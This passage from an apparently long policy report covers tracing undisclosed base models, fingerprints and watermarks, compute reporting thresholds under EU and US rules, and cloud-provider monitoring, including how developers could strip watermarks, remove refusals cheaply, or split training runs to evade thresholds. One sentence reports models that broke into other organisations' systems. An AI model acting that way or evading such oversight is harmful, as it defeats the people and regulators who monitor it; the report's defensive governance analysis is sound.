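If the suspect were no closer to the base than to the control, a score this high would occur less than once in 100 billion tests. The formula treats the two comparisons as independent samples, but they share the same prompts. Correcting for this would lower z to 4.9 at worst, which is still very strong evidence of a difference.

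An examiner who tests a model against many candidate bases needs to correct for the number of tests. A common standard accepts a result if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. Someone who tries 20 unrelated candidates by that standard has a 64% chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.95^20, if the tests are independent). The Holm-Bonferroni method keeps that chance to at most 5% by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and applying the strictest threshold to the smallest. With 50 candidates, the smallest must be below 0.05 ÷ 50 = 0.001, the next below 0.05 ÷ 49, and so on until one fails.

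A z-score of 6.8 easily passes. If the best of the 50 candidates had instead agreed with the suspect on only 49.5% of prompts, its z-score would be about 2.0 and its p-value about 0.02. That would count as a match if the examiner had tried only that candidate, but not if it was the best of 50. Nikolić and colleagues reduce the number of tests by first picking the model most similar to the suspect. They report a match only if that model is a candidate base and is significantly more similar to the suspect than every other candidate and every control.

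The correction accounts only for chance agreement. Two medical models from different companies may agree unusually often because they learned from the same textbooks, and asking more questions will make that similarity more obvious. Nikolić and colleagues ran into this problem: when they used more prompts, more of their reported matches were wrong. With 3,000 prompts per model, across two collections containing more than 600 models in total, 90–95% of the matches they reported were real, and they found 80–90% of the true parents.

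The choice of control models matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of correct matches fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other, which contained many specialised models. Anyone accused based on such a test should ask which controls the examiner used.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, found another weakness when they retested Nikolić and colleagues' method on 56 public models. They sent each model questions in the format its makers recommend, so a base model and its chat version often received them in different formats. At a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs, the method found only 19.4% of related pairs. When every model received plain text, the best of the older methods they tried found 81.6%.

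Their own method uses 40 multiple-choice questions to which the base model consistently gives an answer that differs from the answer key and that an unrelated model rarely chooses. If a suspect model gives the same unusual answers, it is probably related to the base model. At the same 1% false-positive rate, this method found 87.8% of related pairs. Another team needs to confirm the result, and the researchers did not test the method against a company trying to hide a model's origin.

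Even a 1% false positive rate is a problem if a regulator tests every online service. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 services use a particular base model. The test would correctly flag about 88 of them, but it would also flag 99 of the other 9,900, so more than half of the flagged services would not be using the model. The test is much better suited to checking services that a regulator already has other reasons to suspect. Zhang and colleagues say their scores should not be the sole basis for enforcement.

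A developer that shuffled its training data randomly and recorded the order can use a more precise test. Models tend to memorize text from late in training better than text from early on, so an examiner can check whether the suspect model assigns higher probability to the later passages. A model with no connection to that training run should show no such pattern. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tested this on more than 40 fine-tuned models, and in all but six cases the p-value was about one in 100 million or lower. The test needs no control models, but only the developer, or someone the developer has shared the order with, can run it.

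The same study also looked for the pattern in text, without access to the suspect model. This could help investigators who have only a scam message or a propaganda post, but it took either several hundred thousand tokens of text or retraining part of the original model. The method would therefore rarely be worth the effort for a single message.

### Planting marks in models and text

A developer can make a model easier to trace by marking it before release. For one type of mark, often called a fingerprint, the developer trains the model to give particular answers to secret questions. An examiner who knows the questions can ask a suspect model the same ones and check whether its answers match.

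*From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes a fingerprint that spreads an owner's code across many of a model's answers, so that an examiner can recover the code even if some answers change. After fine-tuning on three common instruction datasets, nearly all of the code was still readable in all three model families tested. Randomly deleting up to 40% of the weights did more damage, especially to a small Llama model, but most versions kept enough of the code to identify the owner.

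Text watermarks work differently. Before the model chooses each token, the software uses a secret key to divide the possible tokens into two groups and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one of them. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens. Suppose a passage has 200 tokens and the favoured group would normally account for half of them. Finding 130 favoured tokens instead of the expected 100 gives a z-score of 30 / √50, or about 4.2, which is very unlikely in text without the watermark.

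This works well for a company that runs its own model, but the user of an open-weight model controls the software and can run the model without the watermark. Developers have tried to train watermarks into the weights themselves, but Casper and colleagues cite tests in which fine-tuning, quantisation, merging and pruning could make them undetectable. Tse and colleagues judge that watermarks and fingerprints are harder to maintain in open-weight models than in hosted ones. This is consistent with the encouraging fingerprint results, because a fingerprint only has to survive in the answers to a few chosen questions, while a watermark has to show up in whatever the user generates.

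The bigger obstacle may be that few developers appear to use marks. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten leading families of open-weight language models released in 2025 and found no mention of provenance techniques, though some developers may use marks without saying so. A regulator could require fingerprints in new models and hold a copy of each secret key, but the rule would not cover models already in circulation, and a foreign developer could ignore it.

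### How undisclosed base models have come to light

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu-70B on Hugging Face. People noticed that it performed much like the French company Mistral's unreleased models. Mistral's chief executive then confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked it, and that the company had trained it from Meta's Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues later compared the weights and found a match with Llama 2-70B at a p-value below 10^-307. The p-value for another Meta model of the same size, Llama 3.1-70B, was 0.57, as expected for unrelated models. Because Mistral had already confirmed the model's origin, the case is a useful check that the method works outside the laboratory.

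A dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro model ended less clearly. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared how widely the weights varied in each layer of Pangu and of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The two patterns had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen, and the group's analysis disappeared from the internet. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated models, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7. That comparison makes the result suspicious, but no neutral party was in a position to repeat the analysis. A government laboratory or a university could fill that role at little cost, since the weights were public.

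A careless developer can reveal its base model without anyone running a statistical test. In March 2026 Cursor's maker, Anysphere, released a coding model without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A user found Kimi's name in a model identifier, and Anysphere then acknowledged the connection. Using Kimi was not in itself misconduct, since Moonshot had published the weights for others to build on, but an American customer might still have wanted to know. A disclosure rule of the kind the Trump administration has considered would be easier to enforce if companies expected outsiders to check.

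### What a match can prove

All of these methods test whether one model was derived from another. A match with Llama doesn't show who altered the model, because anyone could have downloaded Llama, or what they changed. To find out whether a model has lost its safeguards, the examiner has to ask it questions that the original would refuse, and even a model that answers them all might belong to a security researcher. The account that uploaded the model is a better clue to who altered it, though the account's owner may only have reposted somebody else's work.

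Examiners cannot run these tests on a model that stays on a private computer. If the owner publishes some of the text it generates, an examiner might find a watermark or enough material for the training-order test, but an ordinary user's output will rarely provide either.

The tests become useful again once police have lawfully seized a computer. Under the British ban on nudification tools, for example, it matters whether a suspect altered the model or downloaded it ready-made. If the file's hash matches a model that a stranger published earlier, the suspect probably downloaded it. If the hash matches no public model but the weights descend from a well-known image generator, somebody has modified that generator privately. To show that the suspect modified it, investigators would still need evidence from the computer such as training images, saved intermediate versions or a record of the commands.

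## Requiring developers to report training, and catching false reports

Provenance tests need a model that somebody has published or that police have seized. A reporting duty can work earlier because the developer has to tell an authority what it is building, sometimes before the model exists. Such a duty suits large training runs, which are hard to hide. Legislators have mostly defined "large" as exceeding a set amount of training compute, called a compute threshold.

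### Who has to report

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that developers should estimate the total before the main training run begins, because companies book chips well in advance. A developer may argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept planned safeguards as grounds for exemption.

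California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, but they do not have to report the training itself. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety procedures and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers less time to report most incidents.

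President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further, requiring companies to tell the federal government about current and planned training runs above 10^26 operations, and about their security measures and test results. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

| Rule | Threshold | What the developer must report | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The model itself, within two weeks; serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
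| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | A public report at release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Much the same; most incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| US order of 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | Training plans, security measures, test results | No longer applies |

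The American fines are small compared with the projects they cover. Even if punishment were certain, a $1 million fine would add less than 1% to the roughly $140 million cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run. Bad publicity may worry a company more. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which is enough to concern its board.

Models that a company uses only internally are a harder case. The EU's duties apply to models placed on the market, but Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are exempt. The Commission counts internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to a service the company provides or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A model used only for research is still outside the definition. A company could therefore train a very large model in secret,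 use it only for experiments and perhaps not have to report it to the EU.

### Calculating training compute

The Commission accepts two methods of calculation. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the operations per second that each can perform at most, and U the share of that maximum actually achieved. The second is the formula from the background section, six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

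For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the second method gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer used 3,000 H100 chips for 61 days (5.27 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, the first method gives 3,000 × 5.27 million × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Both estimates are below the EU threshold.

An inspector can use one method to check the other, because the figures come from different records. If the data-centre logs show 6,000 chips running for those 61 days, then the chips ran at 20% utilisation, half of them were doing something else, or the developer trained on twice as much text as it declared. The developer should be able to show which of these happened.

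The Commission asks for an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. This margin is generous but reasonable, since utilisation is hard to predict and a change from 40% to 50% raises the estimate by a quarter. However, a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, so any estimate over about 7.7 × 10^24 deserves closer review. If the first estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep monitoring its usage and notify the Commission if the total later crosses it.

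Deciding what to count can matter more than measurement error. For the 10^25 threshold, developers must count fine-tuning and the compute used to generate private synthetic data (training text written by a model), including data they discard. They may leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the compute that trained a parent model used for distillation. A company can therefore train one model with an enormous amount of compute, use its answers to train a smaller one, and count only the smaller model's training and the generation of the answers.

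### When modifying a model creates a duty

Under the AI Act, the company that puts a model on the market is its provider. Someone who modifies another company's model can become the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. The European Commission's test is whether the modification used more than one third of the compute that trained the original. Its *General FAQ* repeats this test and adds that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July update from the law firm Mayer Brown, refers to guidelines issued that year and mentions no change to the one-third rule. The guidelines are not binding and the Commission may revise them, so a company near the threshold has reason to check the latest version.

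For the 70-billion-parameter model above, one third is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The fine-tuning run in the background section used 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, so it would have to be 500,000 times larger to reach the threshold. The modifier would have to train the model on another five trillion tokens, which would cost about $2.9 million instead of $6. The attacker that OpenAI's researchers imagined when they tested gpt-oss could afford only about a third of that training if limited to a computing budget of $1 million.

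A modifier who cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model uses a fallback threshold. If the original model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, the amount above which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose. In our example, the fallback would be about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 1/63 of the ordinary threshold but still almost 8,000 times the compute used in the fine-tuning run.

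California's law is even less likely to cover people who modify existing models. It applies to developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 FLOP, so someone who spends $6 altering a huge model does not take on the original developer's duties.

These rules therefore miss nearly all harmful fine-tuning. The one-third test measures how much compute went into a change, but removing a model's refusals takes very little compute and can make the model much more dangerous. The Commission's underlying standard is broader than its test and covers any change that significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing safeguards from a very capable model arguably meets that standard. However, the FAQ describes the compute test as the specific condition for becoming a provider, so a regulator that made this argument would surprise many companies.

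### Whether reporting duties should reach small modifications

The case for extending the duties to developers who modify a model is that they can undo what the original developer was required to do. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, consider three responses: regulating modifiers directly, making original developers reduce the risks of modification, or relying on voluntary guidance and existing liability law. They expect rules for original developers to be necessary, and would add targeted duties for modifiers only where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

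Their order of priorities seems right, at least for reporting. A threshold low enough to catch the $6 run would also catch a hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical notes. At ten minutes per report, one official would need about 15 years of full-time work to read a report for each of the 151,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson who defended the one-third rule on similar grounds, saying that many European businesses modify existing models and should not face every duty for a small change.

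The people of most concern wouldn't file a report, and the authorities wouldn't notice. In the EU, a fraudster who alters a model at home would probably have no duty to report it even if he exceeded the compute threshold, because the duty applies only to models placed on the market, which excludes a model he keeps to himself.

A narrower duty could work for people who publish models. A legislature could require anyone who uploads a modified version of a model with systemic risk to state whether they removed its safeguards, even if they used very little compute. Model hubs could collect these statements and test a sample of the models. This would improve statistics and provide a basis for removing mislabelled files, though most of the statements would come from honest hobbyists.

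Rules on private modification are more useful when they target the original developer. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that the provider can be expected to foresee the effects of small, common changes, such as the removal of refusals. A developer that publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk should therefore have to include fine-tuning attacks in its risk assessment.

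### How a missing or false report comes to light

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute without the developer's help. For an open-weight model, they can read the number of parameters from the files and often find the number of training tokens in the documentation. For a closed model, they have to guess from the developer's known chips, its spending, and the model's speed and performance. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes such estimates, and even those it is fairly confident about may be wrong by a factor of three. An estimate this rough can show that a model which probably used 5 × 10^25 FLOP should have appeared in the Commission's files, but it can't settle whether a model used 9 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

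Employees know much more about a company's training than outsiders do. Suppose 50 people at a company know that it has sent a false report, and each has a 1% chance of informing the authorities within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one informs is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. Colleagues influence one another, so the real figure could be much lower, but it is still far above the chance of catching somebody who works alone. Whistleblower laws are meant to raise each employee's chance of informing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by the state's governor, recommends them as a way to bring out information that companies do not publish.

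SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage serious safety risks if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. An engineer who runs the data centre may know the true chip count but fall outside that group. California's general whistleblower law would probably protect the engineer, but only for reporting something the engineer reasonably believes is illegal.

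EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and an employer that penalizes someone after they report a breach has to prove that it had another reason. The law's main weakness is that most of the companies above the threshold are American or Chinese. A researcher in San Francisco who told EU regulators about a missing notification would have to rely on American law to keep her job, and California's general whistleblower statute covers reports about breaches of state and federal law, but not EU law. An American legislature could close this gap by protecting reports to allied regulators.

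Auditors can look for the same discrepancies without waiting for someone to come forward. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that lawmakers in Illinois and New York were considering annual third-party audits. Illinois has since adopted a requirement that developers be audited, starting in 2028. At the federal level, Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act. Her version would require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only state laws that are less strict.

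An auditor can check a reported compute figure against chip purchases, cloud invoices, job logs and electricity use. The 3,000 chips in the example would consume about 6 gigawatt-hours in 61 days, including their share of servers and cooling. A developer that declared half the true compute would have to explain why it had used twice the expected electricity. EU providers must already record compute and energy consumption in documents that the Commission can request, unless they qualify for the open-source exemption.

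Audits work less well against a company that keeps some of its chips off its books. Auditors paid by the developer also have a reason not to investigate thoroughly, as in financial auditing. The Commission says that outside model evaluation is still developing and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first. The first audits could reasonably concentrate on matching invoices to chip logs, because this work is more established than testing a model for dangerous abilities.

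### How the European Commission has used its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. The maximum fine also applies to a developer that ignores a request or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can therefore punish a false report about compute without first proving that the model is dangerous.

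The AI Office, the European Commission department responsible, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other, according to Mondaq, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The requests followed the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems.

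Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that Chinese companies were among the recipients and that the Commission was still reviewing the replies. A request does not mean that a company has broken the law. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. It is building secure facilities to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

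This is a quick start for an authority that had until then relied mainly on informal talks with companies, but it began with the breach that is easiest to see. Anybody can check whether a company has published a summary of its training data, while finding a false compute figure takes inside information or a careful comparison of records. As far as the Commission has disclosed, neither set of requests focused on compute, so its ability to catch a false notification has not been tested.

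A model missing from the Commission's files isn't necessarily unlawful, because developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line with the rules.

### Whether compute still indicates danger

Critics say that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, and there is good evidence for this. In March 2025, Bommasani and colleagues included DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B in a list of notable frontier models. DeepSeek reported that the model underlying R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A similar calculation for QwQ-32B gives about 3.5 × 10^24. Later training added to both totals, but it would have had to roughly triple them to reach the EU threshold.

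Another example is gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI reported 2.1 million H100-hours of training, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Yet after fine-tuning for harm, the model did about as well on external biology tests as OpenAI's closed model o3. Compute alone would not have triggered a report in the EU or California for any of these three models.

Distillation widens the gap, because the parent model's training does not count. Developers also improve results by letting a model work longer on each question, and no training threshold measures the inference compute this uses.

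Meanwhile, more models are crossing the EU threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Many of them will not be among the most advanced. France and Germany had already pressed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, supported revising the threshold and adding a way for companies to rebut the presumption.

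The two complaints call for opposite changes. A threshold meant to single out the current leaders has to rise as they use more compute, but one meant to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability has to fall as training becomes more efficient. At the lowest rate that Barnett cites, a factor of three per year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^23 in 2026. Lowering the threshold that far would be absurd, because it would presume systemic risk from one of the Commission's own examples, a language model with only one billion parameters that was trained with 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

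Defenders reply that a threshold only selects which developers to examine. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and want lawmakers to be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. Compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training and an inspector can check it against physical records. Test scores are available only once there is a model to test, and a developer could train the model to do badly on the tests.

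That answers the complaint about models caught unnecessarily, since their developers can contest the presumption by doing some paperwork. The complaint about models that the threshold misses still stands, because nobody examines them. In principle, the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. To do so regularly, the Commission needs workable criteria other than compute. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal list marked the threshold review as a priority for 2026 but work on the systemic-risk criteria as something to set aside.

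That order should be reversed. A better threshold would still miss models like R1, but a short set of standard tests at release could find them. The Commission could run these tests on open-weight models without the developer's cooperation.

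## Using cloud providers to spot undisclosed training

An auditor who checks a developer's compute figure relies largely on the developer's own records. But many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which keep separate records for billing. A provider can often tell that a very large job is running even if the customer hasn't reported it.

### What a provider can see

When a customer signs up, the provider learns its name, billing address and payment method. It then sees the internet addresses and devices the customer connects from. Before a large job, the customer has to say how many servers it wants, what kind and for how long. While the job runs, the provider measures power use, traffic between servers and traffic in and out of the data centre to keep the equipment working. Some providers also record how busy each chip's cores and memory are. Seferis and Fist build a detection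 method on these records in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (2026). They note that providers do not collect the customer's code or training data, because that would violate the customer's privacy.

The records are better evidence of a job's size than of its purpose. A provider that rents out 29,000 H100s for 100 days knows that the customer could have performed 10^26 FLOP, but it has to interpret the network traffic to judge whether the customer was training a model. Servers that train a model together constantly exchange updates to the weights, which produces heavy, regular traffic inside the data centre and little with the outside world. Servers that answer users' questions communicate more with the outside, and their workload usually rises and falls with the time of day. However, a climate simulation can look like training, and developers increasingly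 train models on answers the models generate, which mixes training and inference in one job.

Encryption further limits what a provider can see. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit. Confidential computing also protects it during processing, because the chip decrypts the data only inside an area that the provider's software cannot read. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, identifies both as technical safeguards behind providers' promises of confidentiality. On the H100, confidential computing also switches off the counters that show in detail how hard the chip is working. The provider then cannot tell what a job was, but it can still calculate the most compute the job could have used, because the customer cannot hide the number of chips, the hours or the electricity.

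### Finding out who the customer is

A usage record is of little help if the account belongs to a shell company. Banks deal with this through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and who owns it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government require similar checks by companies that rent out computing power.

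One case suggests that know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud providers would fill a gap. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud service. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, this came to light only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. Both the Trump and Biden administrations have proposed general KYC rules for cloud providers. A narrower January 2026 rule already requires buyers of certain chips exported to China to screen remote users as a condition of the sale (Federal Register, 2026).

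A know-your-customer (KYC) requirement for training can exempt small customers. Someone who rents eight chips for an afternoon cannot train a frontier model, and although they could be altering a model's safeguards, an identity check would not reveal that.

### The US rule on remote access

The most ambitious attempt so far to regulate rented compute focuses on customers' nationality. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent those chips in other countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's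 *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, responded with an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, before BIS had considered public comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027. The rule appeared shortly after allegations about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company suspected of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China.

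A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives covered companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). Covered companies are those that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than twenty countries are under such an embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

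TPP measures a chip's speed as its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs up to 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Dividing 12 million by that figure gives 758 chips. With Nvidia's newer B300, 223 chips are enough, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

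An operator cannot stay below the trigger by putting 400 H100s in each of two connected buildings. BIS counts the chips in "linked data centres" together, meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if the link is purely digital. It is less clear whether BIS also combines the access of unrelated customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the trigger as the total access of all covered companies, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as the access of a single company. An operator with two Chinese customers using 400 H100s each would exceed the trigger under WilmerHale's reading but not under Katten's.

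Under the new rule, chip sellers must obtain details of a data centre's KYC checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre won't or can't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This solves the common enforcement problem of companies gaining by not asking, because a seller that fails to get an answer is in nearly the same legal position as one that got a bad answer.

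The duties continue after the chips are sold. If a data centre bought its chips for European customers and later rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. It also counts indirect access, such as when a Singaporean firm trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf. Data centres that already served covered companies above the trigger have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue doing so. BIS decides applications case by case.

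The one notable exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop. The exception is uncertain, because Katten points out that the rule's introduction appears to require a licence for these systems too after the 90 days.

BIS separately requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are used for, because it sees a high risk of diversion there. Recipients headquartered in the US are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports.

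### What 758 chips can do

At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s perform

758 × (4 × 10^14) × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP

in 100 days. They would need about 380 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 and more than ten years to reach 10^26. Their power draw, with cooling and networking, is about one megawatt. In May 2025 BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts, so the line has moved down a long way.

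A covered company that stayed just below the trigger could still use 2.1 million H100-hours in about 115 days, as much as it took to train gpt-oss-120b, without anyone needing a licence.

The right trigger depends on which training run it is supposed to prevent. Seferis and Fist assume that developers want a new model within 18 months. They consider a rule effective if it stretches the work to three years or more, because the state of the art will have advanced by then. By that test, the trigger is too high to stop a run of 10^25 FLOP, which would require a limit of about 260 H100s. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the trigger is stricter than necessary, because a limit of about 2,600 would be enough.

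A limit on capacity is more practical than a limit on total compute because the provider can check it against the contract before the job begins. But it applies regardless of what the chips are doing. The rule covers a Chinese company that runs a customer-service chatbot on 800 H100s but not a French or American company that secretly trains a model on 50,000. It also does not cover chips inside the United States. A regulator looking for undisclosed training in general could copy the ownership checks and the presumption against silence but would have to apply them to large customers of every nationality.

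### Whether BIS had the power

BIS previously told companies that it did not regulate the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale adds that BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its powers to remote access. Congress has not passed it. BIS's support for the bill is hard to explain if it already had the power.

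BIS responds that it regulates the hardware and its use, which export law has long covered. In the rule, BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This argument seems strong for new shipments, because export officials have always asked what a product is for before it leaves, but weaker for a Malaysian data centre that imported its chips lawfully and now only sells computing time. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not specify which prohibition such a data centre's licence would lift.

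BIS also maintains that a control from November 2023 already required a licence whenever a covered company was the buyer or used more than half of a data centre's compute, and that companies that broke it should report themselves. But according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned in May 2025 only that supplying chips for training on behalf of Chinese companies was a sign of possible military-intelligence or weapons use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past arrangements contestable. Until a court settles the matter, a company that reports itself may be admitting to something that was legal, which discourages self-reporting.

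The rule's origin is also odd. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The agency that has to enforce the rule may not have wanted it, though this doesn't make the rule invalid.

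### How suppliers reacted

Suppliers soon went further than the rule required. Leon reports in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*, a summary of reports by CNBC and the Financial Times, that Nvidia's sellers told cloud companies they could not buy chips if any of the computing power went to Chinese clients. The sellers had previously objected only to customers that rented more than half their chips to Chinese companies. Nvidia also stopped server makers from shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia for the time being.

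In practice, the trigger for those sellers' customers is one chip rather than 758. Careful firms applied a restriction more widely than its text required, as in Anthropic's case in June. A regulator who wants small customers to keep their access would have to say so, for example by promising not to penalise sellers that relied on a standard form.

Early evidence suggests that the rule reduces access. Tencent's president told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for its next models, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Tencent has an interest in complaining, but companies rarely warn investors of possible delays without reason.

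### Detecting a job that somebody has split up

Any threshold gives customers a reason to stay below it. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers make several smaller deposits to avoid the report, which is itself a crime. In the AI equivalent, compute structuring, a developer might divide a training run into consecutive jobs or spread it across several accounts and providers. The developer might also disguise the run as another kind of work.

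Seferis and Fist argue that providers could detect all of these under five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training.
- Providers record the measurements described above.
- They know who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to each other or to a central body.
- The developer wants the model within about 18 months.

The method first sorts individual jobs by comparing each job's total compute, speed and traffic between servers with three limits. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as possible training. The limit on a single job's total compute is much lower than the legal threshold so that the method can catch pieces of a larger run. For a legal threshold of 10^26, the suggested limit is 10^24.

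The second step adds up the compute of a customer's suspicious jobs. It combines jobs that follow one another, and jobs that run at the same time if they exchange a lot of data. If the total compute exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed could train a frontier model within three or four years, somebody inspects the customer. Suppose a developer splits a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP into 20 equal jobs. Each uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is far below the legal threshold but above the limit for a single job, so the method flags all 20 and adds them up to the true total.

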